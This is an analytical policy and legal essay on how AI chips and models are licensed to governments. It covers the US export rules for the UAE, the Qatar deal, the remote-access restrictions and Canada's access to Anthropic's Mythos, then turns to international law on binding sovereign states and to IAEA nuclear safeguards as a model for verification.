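BIS explained that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approval. As Morgan Lewis point out, BIS did not define what becoming a US company means. It could require a new headquarters, new owners or only a new place of incorporation. Under the binding text, which does not mention nationality, the approval will expire on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Even if the companies became American in every sense, they would still need BIS to extend their approval or list them again.

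The condition makes sense for the licensor because an American company is subject to American courts and regulators, whereas BIS can reach a foreign one mainly by cutting off its supplies. Turning G42 into a US company would replace a foreign licensee with a domestic one, an option the Emirati defence ministry doesn't have.

Any other company can ask BIS for a place on the list. BIS looks at the applicant's record and ability to comply, and the Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser and decide within 30 days. Exporters still have to apply for licences involving MGX, an Emirati company, but BIS said that it intended to look favourably on those applications.

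#### What the UAE has to do in return

The approval does not override BIS's end-use and end-user controls, which require a licence for certain purposes and recipients even when the goods would not otherwise need one. An Emirati agency on the list therefore still faces limits on who can receive its chips. But the same rule loosened some of these controls. BIS moved the UAE out of a group of countries that raise concerns about missile technology, which ended several restrictions on supplying and supporting the country's missile and drone programmes.

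Beyond that, the published conditions include little about how the government may use its chips. The rule adds no limits on military use or domestic surveillance, and it does not provide for inspections of how agencies use the computing power. BIS stations an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to catch smuggling networks, and exporters must keep records of shipments under Strategic Trade Authorization. These measures could reveal that a server had left a ministry's building, but not which ministry's software was running on it.

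Most of what the UAE agreed to in return is not in the rule. The two governments signed an AI cooperation framework in May 2025, which includes a planned five-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic investment with investment in American AI infrastructure. The agency also based the upgrade on the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent diversion and misuse.

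The UAE government uses chips itself and has promised to stop others on its territory from misusing or diverting them. If it breaks that promise, it could lose its own access to chips, although the rule does not explicitly link the two.

The rule's practical effect is hard to judge. BIS expected it to save exporters only about 50 licence applications a year, worth $950 in paperwork. But a single application can cover a very large order, and a government that no longer needs one also avoids the review. Morgan Lewis expect the rule to become the template if Washington offers similar treatment to other partners.

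### Qatar

The next Gulf deal followed the template only loosely. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) reports that on 23 November the department agreed with the Qatari government to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to American-operated data centres in Qatar. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI under an executive order.

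Unlike the UAE government's approval, the deal has a cap and an end date. It also gives a national company a share from the start, whereas Emirati state-owned corporations must seek approval separately. The announcement does not mention chips for Qatari ministries or armed forces. The Qatari government is a party to the deal but not a named user, which makes it a guarantor.

Operators must meet security requirements for physical access to the chips and remote access to their computing power, and must check who their customers are. BIS will monitor compliance continually. The department described the requirements as similar to those in its earlier deals in the region, which suggests that Saudi Arabia and the UAE accepted comparable terms.

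American operators would control two-thirds of the chips. The United States would not have to trust Qatar as much, because it could punish those operators at home for breaking the rules. Qatar's conduct would still matter for all 300,000 chips, because every site is on its territory.

The deal looks much like the top tier of the draft that the department withdrew in March. It covers more than 200,000 chips and comes with security terms. The department also linked it to a May 2025 economic partnership, which it valued at $1.2 trillion or more and which includes Qatari investment in the United States. Washington dropped the general rule but kept asking for the same things, one country at a time. It can now vary the terms more freely, but other governments have less idea of what they would have to do to qualify.

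### Countries that face new restrictions

Four days before the Qatar announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau judged that these countries presented a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add others.

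Exporters do not need the licence if the chips are going to a company with its headquarters in the United States, as long as they report the shipments. The exemption, as stated, does not cover the five governments. If a Brazilian health ministry wants its own AI chips, its supplier now needs a licence, but a supplier shipping to an American cloud company in Brazil does not. If State A were the sixth country on the list, its simplest way to get a data centre would be to let an American company own the facility.

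The rule also covers renting. Previously, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could sometimes rent access to the same chip in a data centre abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to any country if they know the chips will provide significant computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million in total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one.

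The obligation continues after delivery. If an operator receives chips for a permitted purpose and later starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change, even if it was not involved in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get one. BIS exempted the kind of recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

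This control also applies to the UAE, because BIS placed it among the end-use controls that approved recipients must still obey. If G42 or an Emirati agency rented computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company, it would need a licence despite being on the list. This is one of the few specific limits on what approved Emirati recipients may do with their computing power, and it depends on the customer's identity rather than how the customer uses that power.

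The rule makes governments answerable for companies on their territory. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might restrict imports from them, require new licences for chip exports to them, lower their status in the export control system or blacklist the people and companies involved. Malaysia and Thailand could face these penalties even if they had promised nothing, whereas a guarantor is normally liable for someone else's behaviour only after making a promise.

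This approach has some merit, because a government that ignores illegal trade in its ports can cause as much damage as one that takes part in it. The aviation regulators also penalise countries for weak oversight. But the FAA applies ICAO's standards, whereas BIS sets the test for AI chips itself, and other governments had no vote on it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule added new controls and formally removed most of the 2025 framework, including the licence requirement for model weights. As a result, the general rules are now stricter about renting a few hundred chips to a Chinese company than about sending a new model's weights to a foreign ministry, although the weights would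 give the ministry far more lasting independence.

### Access from a company

A company has also given governments access without a deal over chips. In April 2026 Anthropic began to offer Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to about 50 organisations. It withheld the model from the public because hackers could use it too. The programme, Project Glasswing, lets participants search their own systems for flaws and repair them. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

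On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to Claude Mythos. Most provide critical infrastructure, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a Financial Times list of the countries, which includes Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, all on friendly terms with the United States. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also had access.

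Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, confirmed that his government was among the new participants in the programme, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). The user is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency. In BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*, Solomon said the purposes were to understand vulnerabilities, test systems responsibly and better protect public services, infrastructure and data.

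Canada's arrangement is the closest of these cases to an ordinary licence. It specifies a user within the state and a purpose, and the user had to qualify first. Anthropic hosts the model, so it can close the account, but it would find it harder to verify that the model is used for that purpose. A flaw that a defender finds in widely used software is also useful to an attacker, and the centre's parent agency has a legal mandate for cyber operations abroad as well as for defence. If the licence allowed only defensive work, its success would depend on the agency keeping that work separate from its other operations.

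Anthropic expanded the programme after several weeks of work with partners that included the US government, itself a participant. The government could also overrule the company. Ten days after Canada's access became public, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, according to Rieger (2026) in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*. ENISA lost its access after the order, but some early participants kept theirs, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

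Some Canadians were uneasy about the arrangement even before that. Jon Ferguson, a vice-president at the body that runs Canada's internet domain, suspected that the model's reputation owed much to marketing, but still thought the model exposed the country's weakness without its own AI capacity.

### Users, guarantors and graded countries

The table sorts these arrangements by the role that the state plays in each.

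| Arrangement | Who receives the technology | Role of the state | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 framework, 18 allies | Companies in the country | Graded, as in jurisdictional certification | Rescinded, never enforced |
| 2025 framework, countries with raised caps | Buyers in the country | Guarantor | Rescinded, never enforced |
| Saudi Arabia's assurances | Buyers in the country | Guarantor | No reported end |
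| Draft rule of 2026 | Buyers in the country | Guarantor | Withdrawn |
| UAE rule | Government agencies, G42 and Core42, eight US companies | User and guarantor | In force |
| Qatar deal | QAI and US operators | Guarantor | Agreed, runs through 2028 |
| November 2026 rule, five countries | Buyers whose suppliers get a licence | Graded, with penalties for tolerating evasion | In force |
| Access to Mythos, Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | User | Granted in June 2026 |

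Guarantor is the most common role, probably because it requires the least of both sides. The licensor gets a government that will police its own territory, and that government does not have to open its ministries to outsiders.

Jurisdictional certification exists only in a rough form. The United States graded the 18 allies and the five restricted countries, but it is a supplier state with commercial and military interests in the outcome, whereas Trager and colleagues proposed certification by an international body. The American grades also covered less, since BIS mainly considered whether chips and weights would reach US adversaries. A country could earn a good grade by preventing any chips from being diverted and still have no rules about the safe use of AI.

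The state is clearly a user in only two of the cases, the UAE and Canada. The UAE's approval covers the whole government, including its armed forces, and does not name a purpose. It comes from a supplier state that can change its regulations. Canada's access covers one agency's use of one model for defensive work, and it came from a private company with no legal authority over Canada.

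## Can a sovereign state be bound by a licence in law?

The UAE's ministries and Canada's cyber security centre use American AI on terms that others set, but neither case shows whether such terms bind a state in law. One objection is that a licence needs a superior, which a sovereign state does not have. Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter makes the sovereign equality of its members a founding principle. Governments cared enough about the principle to restate it in 1970, and Koskenniemi and Kari (2020) ask in *Sovereign Equality* why they did so when the Charter already contained it.

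The UN is not a superior in the ordinary sense either. Article 2(7) of its Charter bars it from intervening in matters that are essentially domestic, except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures. Any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto those measures.

### Consent and the freedom not to sell

States can bind themselves, however. Under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work, the parties to a treaty must carry it out in good faith. Article 27 stops a government from using its domestic law to justify breaking one. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. It does accept many of the rules as customary law, which binds states because they follow it in the belief that they must.

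After the First World War, Germany agreed to open the Kiel Canal to the ships of all countries at peace with it. In 1921 it turned away a ship carrying munitions to Poland, arguing that a sovereign state could not sign away its right, as a neutral, to refuse such cargo. Germany lost the resulting court case in 1923. The judges reasoned that the power to make such promises is itself part of sovereignty.

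The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, went further in *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), its judgment on Nicaragua's complaint that the United States had armed rebels and mined Nicaraguan ports. The judges found nothing to prevent a state from making a binding commitment even about how it holds elections. They added that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those it has accepted. State A could therefore promise to keep its army away from a foreign model, but it would have no such duty until it did.

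If State A signed only because it had no other source of chips, it would still be bound. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force, and economic dependence does not count as force. Critics can fairly say that State A had little choice, but its consent would be valid.

Consent must also take a legal form. In 1979 Nicaragua's incoming government told the Organization of American States that it intended to govern democratically, and the US Congress later accused it of breaking its commitments. The International Court of Justice found that Nicaragua had made only a political pledge. It added that even a binding promise would have been owed to the organisation, which alone could have monitored it. If State A gave the United States an assurance about AI that merely described its intentions, the United States would have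 no legal claim when those intentions changed. If State A made its promise to an international body, a supplier state might have no right to enforce it on its own.

Vague promises also cause trouble. In *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*, Yee (2026) asks what "alignment" on export controls requires under a US-Taiwan trade agreement.

A supplier can also stop selling, even to a state that has never accepted a licence. Stopping sales does not entitle it to compensation or inspections.

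### Treaty, export law or contract

A licensor can put the same condition, such as "civilian use only", into a treaty, into its own export law or into a contract. The choice determines who can change the condition and what happens if the licensed state breaks it.

| Legal form | Who can change it alone | Who judges a breach | What the licensor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty duty | Neither government, unless the treaty allows it | Each government for itself, or a court that both have accepted | Demand that the breach stop, claim reparation, suspend or end the treaty if the breach is serious enough |
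| Condition in the supplier state's export law | The supplier state | The supplier state's officials | Revoke licences, refuse new ones, penalise exporters |
| Contract with a firm | Neither side, unless the contract lets the firm revise its terms | The court or arbitrators that the contract names | Close the account, claim damages |

A treaty is the hardest of the three to escape. If it has no clause on leaving, a party can withdraw only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice. Suppliers cannot bind State A by agreeing a treaty among themselves, because Article 35 requires a state outside the treaty to accept any duty in writing. The members of Trager and colleagues' International AI Organization could refuse to trade with an outsider, but they could not impose a legal duty on it.

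Courts are of limited help with treaties because no court has automatic authority over states. The International Court of Justice could hear Nicaragua's claims against the United States because both countries had accepted its jurisdiction. The United States still took no part in the main hearing and never paid compensation. Nicaragua dropped the claim in 1991, after a change of government.

Under export law, the supplier state can rewrite its conditions without asking the licensee. The July 2026 rule for the UAE shows how freely it can do so. The rule relaxed US conditions, and Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, thought it unclear what the United States had obtained in return. A government that can relax a rule without a clear bargain can also tighten it without one. China has this power too. Its commerce ministry is adding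 40 products, some of them in AI, to a list of goods that exporters must register before shipment, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

If State A breaks an American export condition, it has not necessarily broken international law. Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of draft articles by the UN's legal experts, a state commits a wrongful act only if it breaches an international obligation, and an American rule does not create one for State A. The United States could cut off supplies, but it could not claim reparation unless State A had promised the United States that it would obey the rule.

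A contract is the most familiar form of licence, and states enter into contracts constantly. In a dispute over bonds it had issued, Ukraine argued that it had no capacity to issue them because its officials had flagrantly breached its constitution, according to an extract from the judgment in Hearsay, an Australian legal journal. The UK Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2023, although it let Ukraine go to trial on whether Russia had forced it into the deal by threatening violence. State A would probably also fail if it argued in an English court that its defence minister had lacked the authority to buy a subscription.

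A firm that licenses AI to a state cannot use the remedies that treaty law gives to states, and it has to obey its own government. Canada could have complied with every term of its arrangement with Anthropic and still lost access under the American order of June 2026.

### What the court said about cutting off trade

Nicaragua also argued that US economic measures, taken together, amounted to unlawful intervention in its affairs. The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent, and declared a general trade embargo on 1 May 1985.

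The International Court of Justice disagreed. It could not regard the measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, because a state need not keep trading with another for longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or another specific legal obligation requires it to. A supplier state that has promised nothing may therefore stop supplying AI chips for almost any reason.

However, the United States and Nicaragua had signed a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation in 1956, and the International Court of Justice tested each measure against it. Ending aid did not break the treaty, because aid is voluntary and the American law that authorised it made it depend on the president's view of Nicaragua's conduct. The sugar cut did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. The embargo did, and it also broke the guarantee of free navigation. The United States had given notice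 to end the treaty on the day it imposed the embargo, but the treaty required a year's notice. The court held by twelve votes to three that the embargo breached the treaty.

The United States might still have avoided liability under a clause allowing measures "necessary" to protect its essential security. The judges decided for themselves whether the embargo met that test, noting that the clause did not refer to what a party "considers necessary". They found no evidence that Nicaragua had become a threat in May 1985, because neither its policies nor American criticism of them had changed in four years.

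The ruling on aid is the closest parallel to a licence under export law, because the recipient knew from the start that the supplier would judge its conduct. The embargo resembles withdrawing AI access that a treaty has guaranteed.

### Suspending a treaty and taking countermeasures

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows a government to suspend or end a treaty after a "material breach". A party commits one by repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or by violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. Running a secret weapons programme on a licensed model would qualify, but using the model for one unapproved tax audit probably would not.

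If a treaty has only two parties, the injured one can invoke a breach on its own to end or suspend the treaty. If it has more, the others must agree unanimously to end it or suspend it for everyone, although a party specially affected by the breach can suspend it between itself and the offender. Any party except the offender can also suspend it for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position, as might happen with a licence meant to prevent an AI arms race. The drafters can replace these rules with their own. A licensor that knows about a breach but continues to perform the treaty as normal may lose the right to invoke it.

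A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that is lawful because it responds to another state's illegal act. A supplier that has promised nothing doesn't need this doctrine, since refusing to sell is already lawful. The doctrine matters when the supplier owes State A something, such as continued access or the release of State A's money held in the supplier's banks.

The International Law Commission's commentary on the articles sets limits on countermeasures. The injured state must first demand that the offender comply and offer to negotiate, though it can act at once to protect its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate and aim to bring the offender back into compliance, not to punish it. They should be reversible as far as possible, must end when the offender complies, and must not affect obligations that protect fundamental human rights. A state that takes countermeasures after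 wrongly accusing another may have to answer for its own breach.

Reversibility matters especially for chips that the licensor can switch off remotely. A temporary shutdown could be a lawful countermeasure, but permanently destroying State A's chips would look like punishment, since the commission treats irreparable damage as punitive. The licensor can avoid much of this argument by getting State A's consent to remote shutdown in advance, because valid consent makes an act lawful as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent.

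Countries not harmed by the breach are in a weaker position. They can demand that it stop if State A owed the obligation to a group that includes them, but the commission called countermeasures by uninjured states "controversial". A licence with many licensors should therefore specify which of them may respond, and how.

### Whose conduct counts as the state's

State A's army, ministries, courts and local authorities are all part of the state. Under the International Law Commission's articles, their acts are the state's acts, even when soldiers or officials exceed their authority or disobey orders.

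A company's conduct counts as the state's if the company is using governmental powers that the law gives it, if it is in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. State ownership alone is not enough. The test depends on what the company was doing, unlike the UAE rule, which excludes state-owned corporations.

A state's control over a group or company is hard to prove. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Nicaraguan rebels, yet the International Court of Justice did not find that it controlled them closely enough for all their acts to count as its own. By that standard, a licensor would struggle to hold State A responsible for a national AI company's sale to a forbidden customer just because the government owned the company's shares and had paid for its chips.

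If a guarantor promises to prevent diversion, the licensor does not have to prove that officials ordered it. State A would then want to promise only reasonable efforts, because no government can stop every smuggler.

### Immunity from suit and seizure

State immunity protects a government from judgment in another country's courts, and separately protects its property from seizure. In 1812 the US Supreme Court refused to let two Americans recover a ship that the French navy had taken and armed. As governments went into business, many countries made an exception for commercial activity. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, the nature of an activity, not its purpose, determines whether it is commercial, so buying boots for an army counts. A defence ministry's subscription to a hosted model would probably be commercial too, so the provider could sue over it if the deal had enough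 connection with the United States.

An AI provider would find it easier to win a case against a state than to collect the money. American courts can generally order the seizure of a foreign state's property only if it is used for commercial activity in the United States. Military property under a defence ministry's control stays protected even if the government has waived its immunity in the contract. An American court also could not have servers removed from an army base in State A. The provider's most useful remedy is therefore to close the account, which it can do without going to court.

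Immunity also protects the licensor. State A's courts could not normally hear a case against BIS for refusing a licence, because controlling exports is a governmental act.

### Trade law's security exception

Chips are goods, and the World Trade Organization's main agreement on goods generally forbids members to restrict exports. A supplier state that refuses a licence therefore usually relies on the security exception in Article XXI. The article allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another emergency in international relations. The 1956 treaty lacked the quoted words. A similar clause applies to services such as hosted access.

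Governments long used the exception sparingly, which *Security Exception in WTO Law* calls a "culture of restraint". The United States maintains that each member alone decides whether its action qualifies. According to Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, most other members reject this view, and so does every panel (a group of experts appointed to hear a dispute) that has considered the matter. The panels think they can review at least part of the decision.

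WTO panels have sometimes ruled for the government that claimed the security exception. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's defence of its restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, after checking that an emergency existed. The Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the Limits of WTO Security Exceptions* describes three later outcomes. Saudi Arabia succeeded in part in a dispute with Qatar over intellectual property, but the two countries settled before WTO members had adopted the panel's report. In late 2022 panels rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. Another panel rejected the American defence in a dispute over origin labels.

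The United States appealed, but the WTO's Appellate Body has no members to hear the appeals. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported in September 2026 that the United States had again blocked the WTO from starting to choose members. A panel report does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can appeal to avoid being bound.

All these disputes concerned the clause on emergencies. A separate clause covers trade in arms and in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. It would fit a refusal to sell chips to State A's defence ministry better than a refusal to sell them to its hospitals. To justify refusing the hospitals, the supplier would have to argue that the army might use the same machines, or that an emergency existed.

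### If access were a right

The supplier needs no reason to end AI access if it is a privilege, but if it is a treaty right, the supplier needs a legal ground such as a material breach or a security exception, and State A can claim compensation if there is none. State A would still have to meet conditions, as under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which joins a right to peaceful use with duties. Under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention, even a state outside a treaty can hold a right under it but must comply with its conditions. Under Article 37, the parties cannot revoke that right without the holder's consent if they intended to require that consent.

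A right to use AI would not by itself oblige anyone to sell it. A supplier state would also have to promise to supply it, or at least to approve exports. The supplier would probably insist on a security exception, and State A's protection would depend on how that exception was worded. If it covered measures "necessary" for security, a court could review the supplier's reasons, as the International Court of Justice did in Nicaragua v. United States. State A would have a much weaker case if the exception covered any measure the supplier "considers necessary".

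State A has good reason to want more than a privilege, because it would be risky to rebuild a health service around a model that a foreign official could withdraw overnight. But the supplier also has good reason to refuse a guarantee that would make it keep supplying a misused system during a long notice period. They could agree on a year's notice for policy changes and immediate suspension for a proven military breach.

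State A's people may have some of the strongest legal protection. In 1997 a UN committee on economic and social rights distinguished between putting pressure on a country's leaders and inflicting suffering on its most vulnerable people, as the International Law Commission notes in its discussion of countermeasures. If a licensor punished State A's army by switching off a model that the country's hospitals used to diagnose patients, it would have trouble defending the decision, at least if it had promised to supply the hospitals.

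### State A's army breaks a civil-use condition

Suppose a licence gives State A 100,000 chips and access to a hosted model on condition that it uses them only for civilian purposes. The licence allows the defence ministry to use them for payroll, pensions and medical care. The army then starts running targeting software in the national data centre at night and asks the hosted model to help plan strikes. The licensor has proof of both.

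Under a treaty with the supplier state, the army's conduct is State A's conduct. The supplier can demand that it stop and ask for guarantees that it will not happen again. Civilian use was the point of the agreement, so the breach is probably material, which would let the supplier suspend the treaty in whole or in part. It could halt new deliveries of chips but keep the hospitals' access open. It must normally give three months' notice before suspending or ending the treaty, unless the case is urgent or the treaty contains a faster procedure. The supplier can also claim reparation, but it may have lost no money, in which case it can expect at most an acknowledgement or an apology. It can't demand the chips back unless the treaty provides for their return.

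State A might reply that it was under attack. Lawful self-defence can excuse a breach. Necessity can too, but only if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other side. The excuse lasts only as long as the danger. A licensor that expects its licensee to face an invasion should specify in the licence whether an attack excuses a breach.

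Under export law, the supplier state can act the same day. It can revoke outstanding licences, refuse new ones, blacklist the ministry and penalise an exporter that knowingly helped. It does not have to prove a material breach or wait while State A argues about self-defence. But State A has no duty under international law to stop unless it made a separate promise, and the chips in its data centre keep working.

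Under a contract, the model provider can close the defence ministry's account on its own. It could sue for damages in the court the contract names, but it would struggle to show a loss or to seize anything of value. The chipmaker can at most withhold repairs and updates, if the contract allows it. Neither company can make the army stop using the data centre.

A supplier state that discovers the breach may also have a legal duty. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act shares responsibility if the act would also be unlawful for the helper. If the strikes broke the laws of war, the supplier state could be liable too if it kept supplying the army.

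The proof might also turn out to be wrong. If the supplier state had suspended a treaty because of it, State A could claim restored access and compensation for its losses, but there might be no court to hear the claim. Under a contract, State A could sue the provider, but the provider's terms would probably cap the damages. Under export law, it could ask the officials who made the mistake to reconsider, or it could bring a WTO case. The supplier state could stall that case by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has no members.

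## How do nuclear safeguards check what a state does?

In that example the licensor had proof of the breach, which few outside bodies can get about a government. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most experience of trying. It has inspected nuclear material in sovereign states since the 1960s, and proposals for checking AI often use it as a model.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons and requires the rest to sign safeguards agreements with the IAEA. The standard agreement is "comprehensive", meaning it covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in the country, whoever owns it. The government is therefore responsible for the fuel in a privately run reactor as well as the material it uses in its own laboratories.

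### From declaration to yearly conclusion

The state first declares its nuclear material, sends the IAEA the design of each facility that will hold any, and sets up a national office to account for the material. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors compare each design with the building and look for places where someone could remove material unnoticed. After that, operators record every movement of material and the state reports the changes.

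The IAEA balances the books for each part of a facility with a simple sum:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock*

If the material is in solid items such as fuel rods, inspectors can count them, and the difference between the recorded and measured amounts should be zero. In a plant that handles liquids, powders or gases, the difference is almost never zero, because every measurement has an error. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs. Inspectors therefore check whether the difference is larger than measurement error could explain. In 2003 Japanese officials disclosed a shortfall of about 206 kilograms at the Tokai reprocessing plant, about 3 per cent of all the plutonium it had separated. They attributed most of it to waste, radioactive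 decay and poor estimates, and nobody showed that any had gone to a weapon.

Inspectors can't watch every storeroom all the time, so they seal containers and install cameras. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container. A camera above a pool of spent fuel takes pictures often enough to catch anyone moving a heavy cask. These devices preserve what the IAEA calls "continuity of knowledge", so inspectors don't have to measure everything again at each visit. If the record has a gap, inspectors have to re-establish how much material is there.

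On a routine inspection, inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items, take samples and check seals. They may give as little as 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and can make some visits unannounced. The IAEA can also request a "special inspection" of other places if the state's explanations are inadequate. A government can reject individual inspectors, but repeated refusals can be referred to the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors.

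Every year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state. The most favourable, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA reached it for 75 states in its report on 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted the same inspection powers. For those 63, it can conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful activities. It drew no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

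The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements, and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. The five recognised nuclear powers allow inspection only at facilities they choose, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept inspection of particular items. The safeguards department has somewhat fewer than 1,000 staff and a regular budget of roughly €160 million a year, less than a tenth of what State A's data centre would cost.

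### Eight kilograms and one month

The IAEA measures missing nuclear material against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It also sets a "detection time", which is how quickly inspectors have to notice that material is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
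| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The quantities allow for the material a state would lose while making its first weapon. The times depend on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA pessimistically assumes the state already has hidden workshops, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part. Under that assumption, a state could turn pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium into a weapon within weeks. Low-enriched uranium would need further enrichment first, which gives inspectors more time.

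Both figures have critics. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about six kilograms of plutonium, and an experienced designer could use less. A state that needed ten days to convert its material could finish well before a monthly inspection. The goals guide how often and how thoroughly inspectors check, so passing shows only that diversion would have been risky.

Outsiders can still use the goals as a fixed standard for judging delays. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that in July 2025, six weeks after inspectors lost access to Iran's highly enriched uranium, the agency reminded Iran that verification was already overdue.

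### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement. Inspectors visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha about twice a year and accounted for the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

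After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium for a weapon from its declared fuel. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found it all present. The war then interrupted the effort. In July 1991 the Board found Iraq in non-compliance, and inspectors later destroyed or removed what remained of the programme.

Until then, the IAEA had concentrated on nuclear material that states declared. During the 1990s it affirmed its right to special inspections, asked states to report new facilities as soon as they decided to build them, and began taking dust samples. A cotton cloth wiped across a surface can pick up uranium particles that reveal enrichment years after it took place.

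The largest change was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement to the safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and exports of listed items. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on site, and can visit other locations to resolve an inconsistency. The government may hide trade secrets, but it must offer inspectors another way to answer their questions. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in 2024, 137 had a protocol in force.

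The IAEA also began to assess each country as a whole, an approach called the "State-level concept", which Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat as the latest stage in the safeguards system's development. Analysts work out how a state could obtain bomb material, then focus inspections on the most plausible routes. They combine the state's declarations with satellite images, trade data and published research. The method saves effort in countries with little to hide, but some governments, including Russia's, objected that it could let intelligence and politics influence how closely the IAEA looks at each state. An AI inspectorate that relied on tips from rival powers would face the same objection.

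Inspections can also clear a state of suspicion. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own search teams then found no such programme. A licensor might likewise ignore an inspector's finding that State A had kept its promises.

### How suppliers tie sales to inspections

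Many states accept inspections because they want nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting governments formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, now has 48 members. Since 1992 its guidelines have made "full-scope" safeguards a condition of supplying reactors, fuel and other major nuclear items to states without nuclear weapons. The buyer must accept inspection of all its nuclear material, including any it made itself or bought elsewhere. For AI, an equivalent rule would let State A buy a foreign chip only if it opened all its data centres to inspection.

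The guidelines are not a treaty, and members have made exceptions. In 2008 the group exempted India, which still keeps part of its nuclear industry outside inspection. China has continued to build reactors in Pakistan, arguing that it had committed to do so before it joined the group in 2004.

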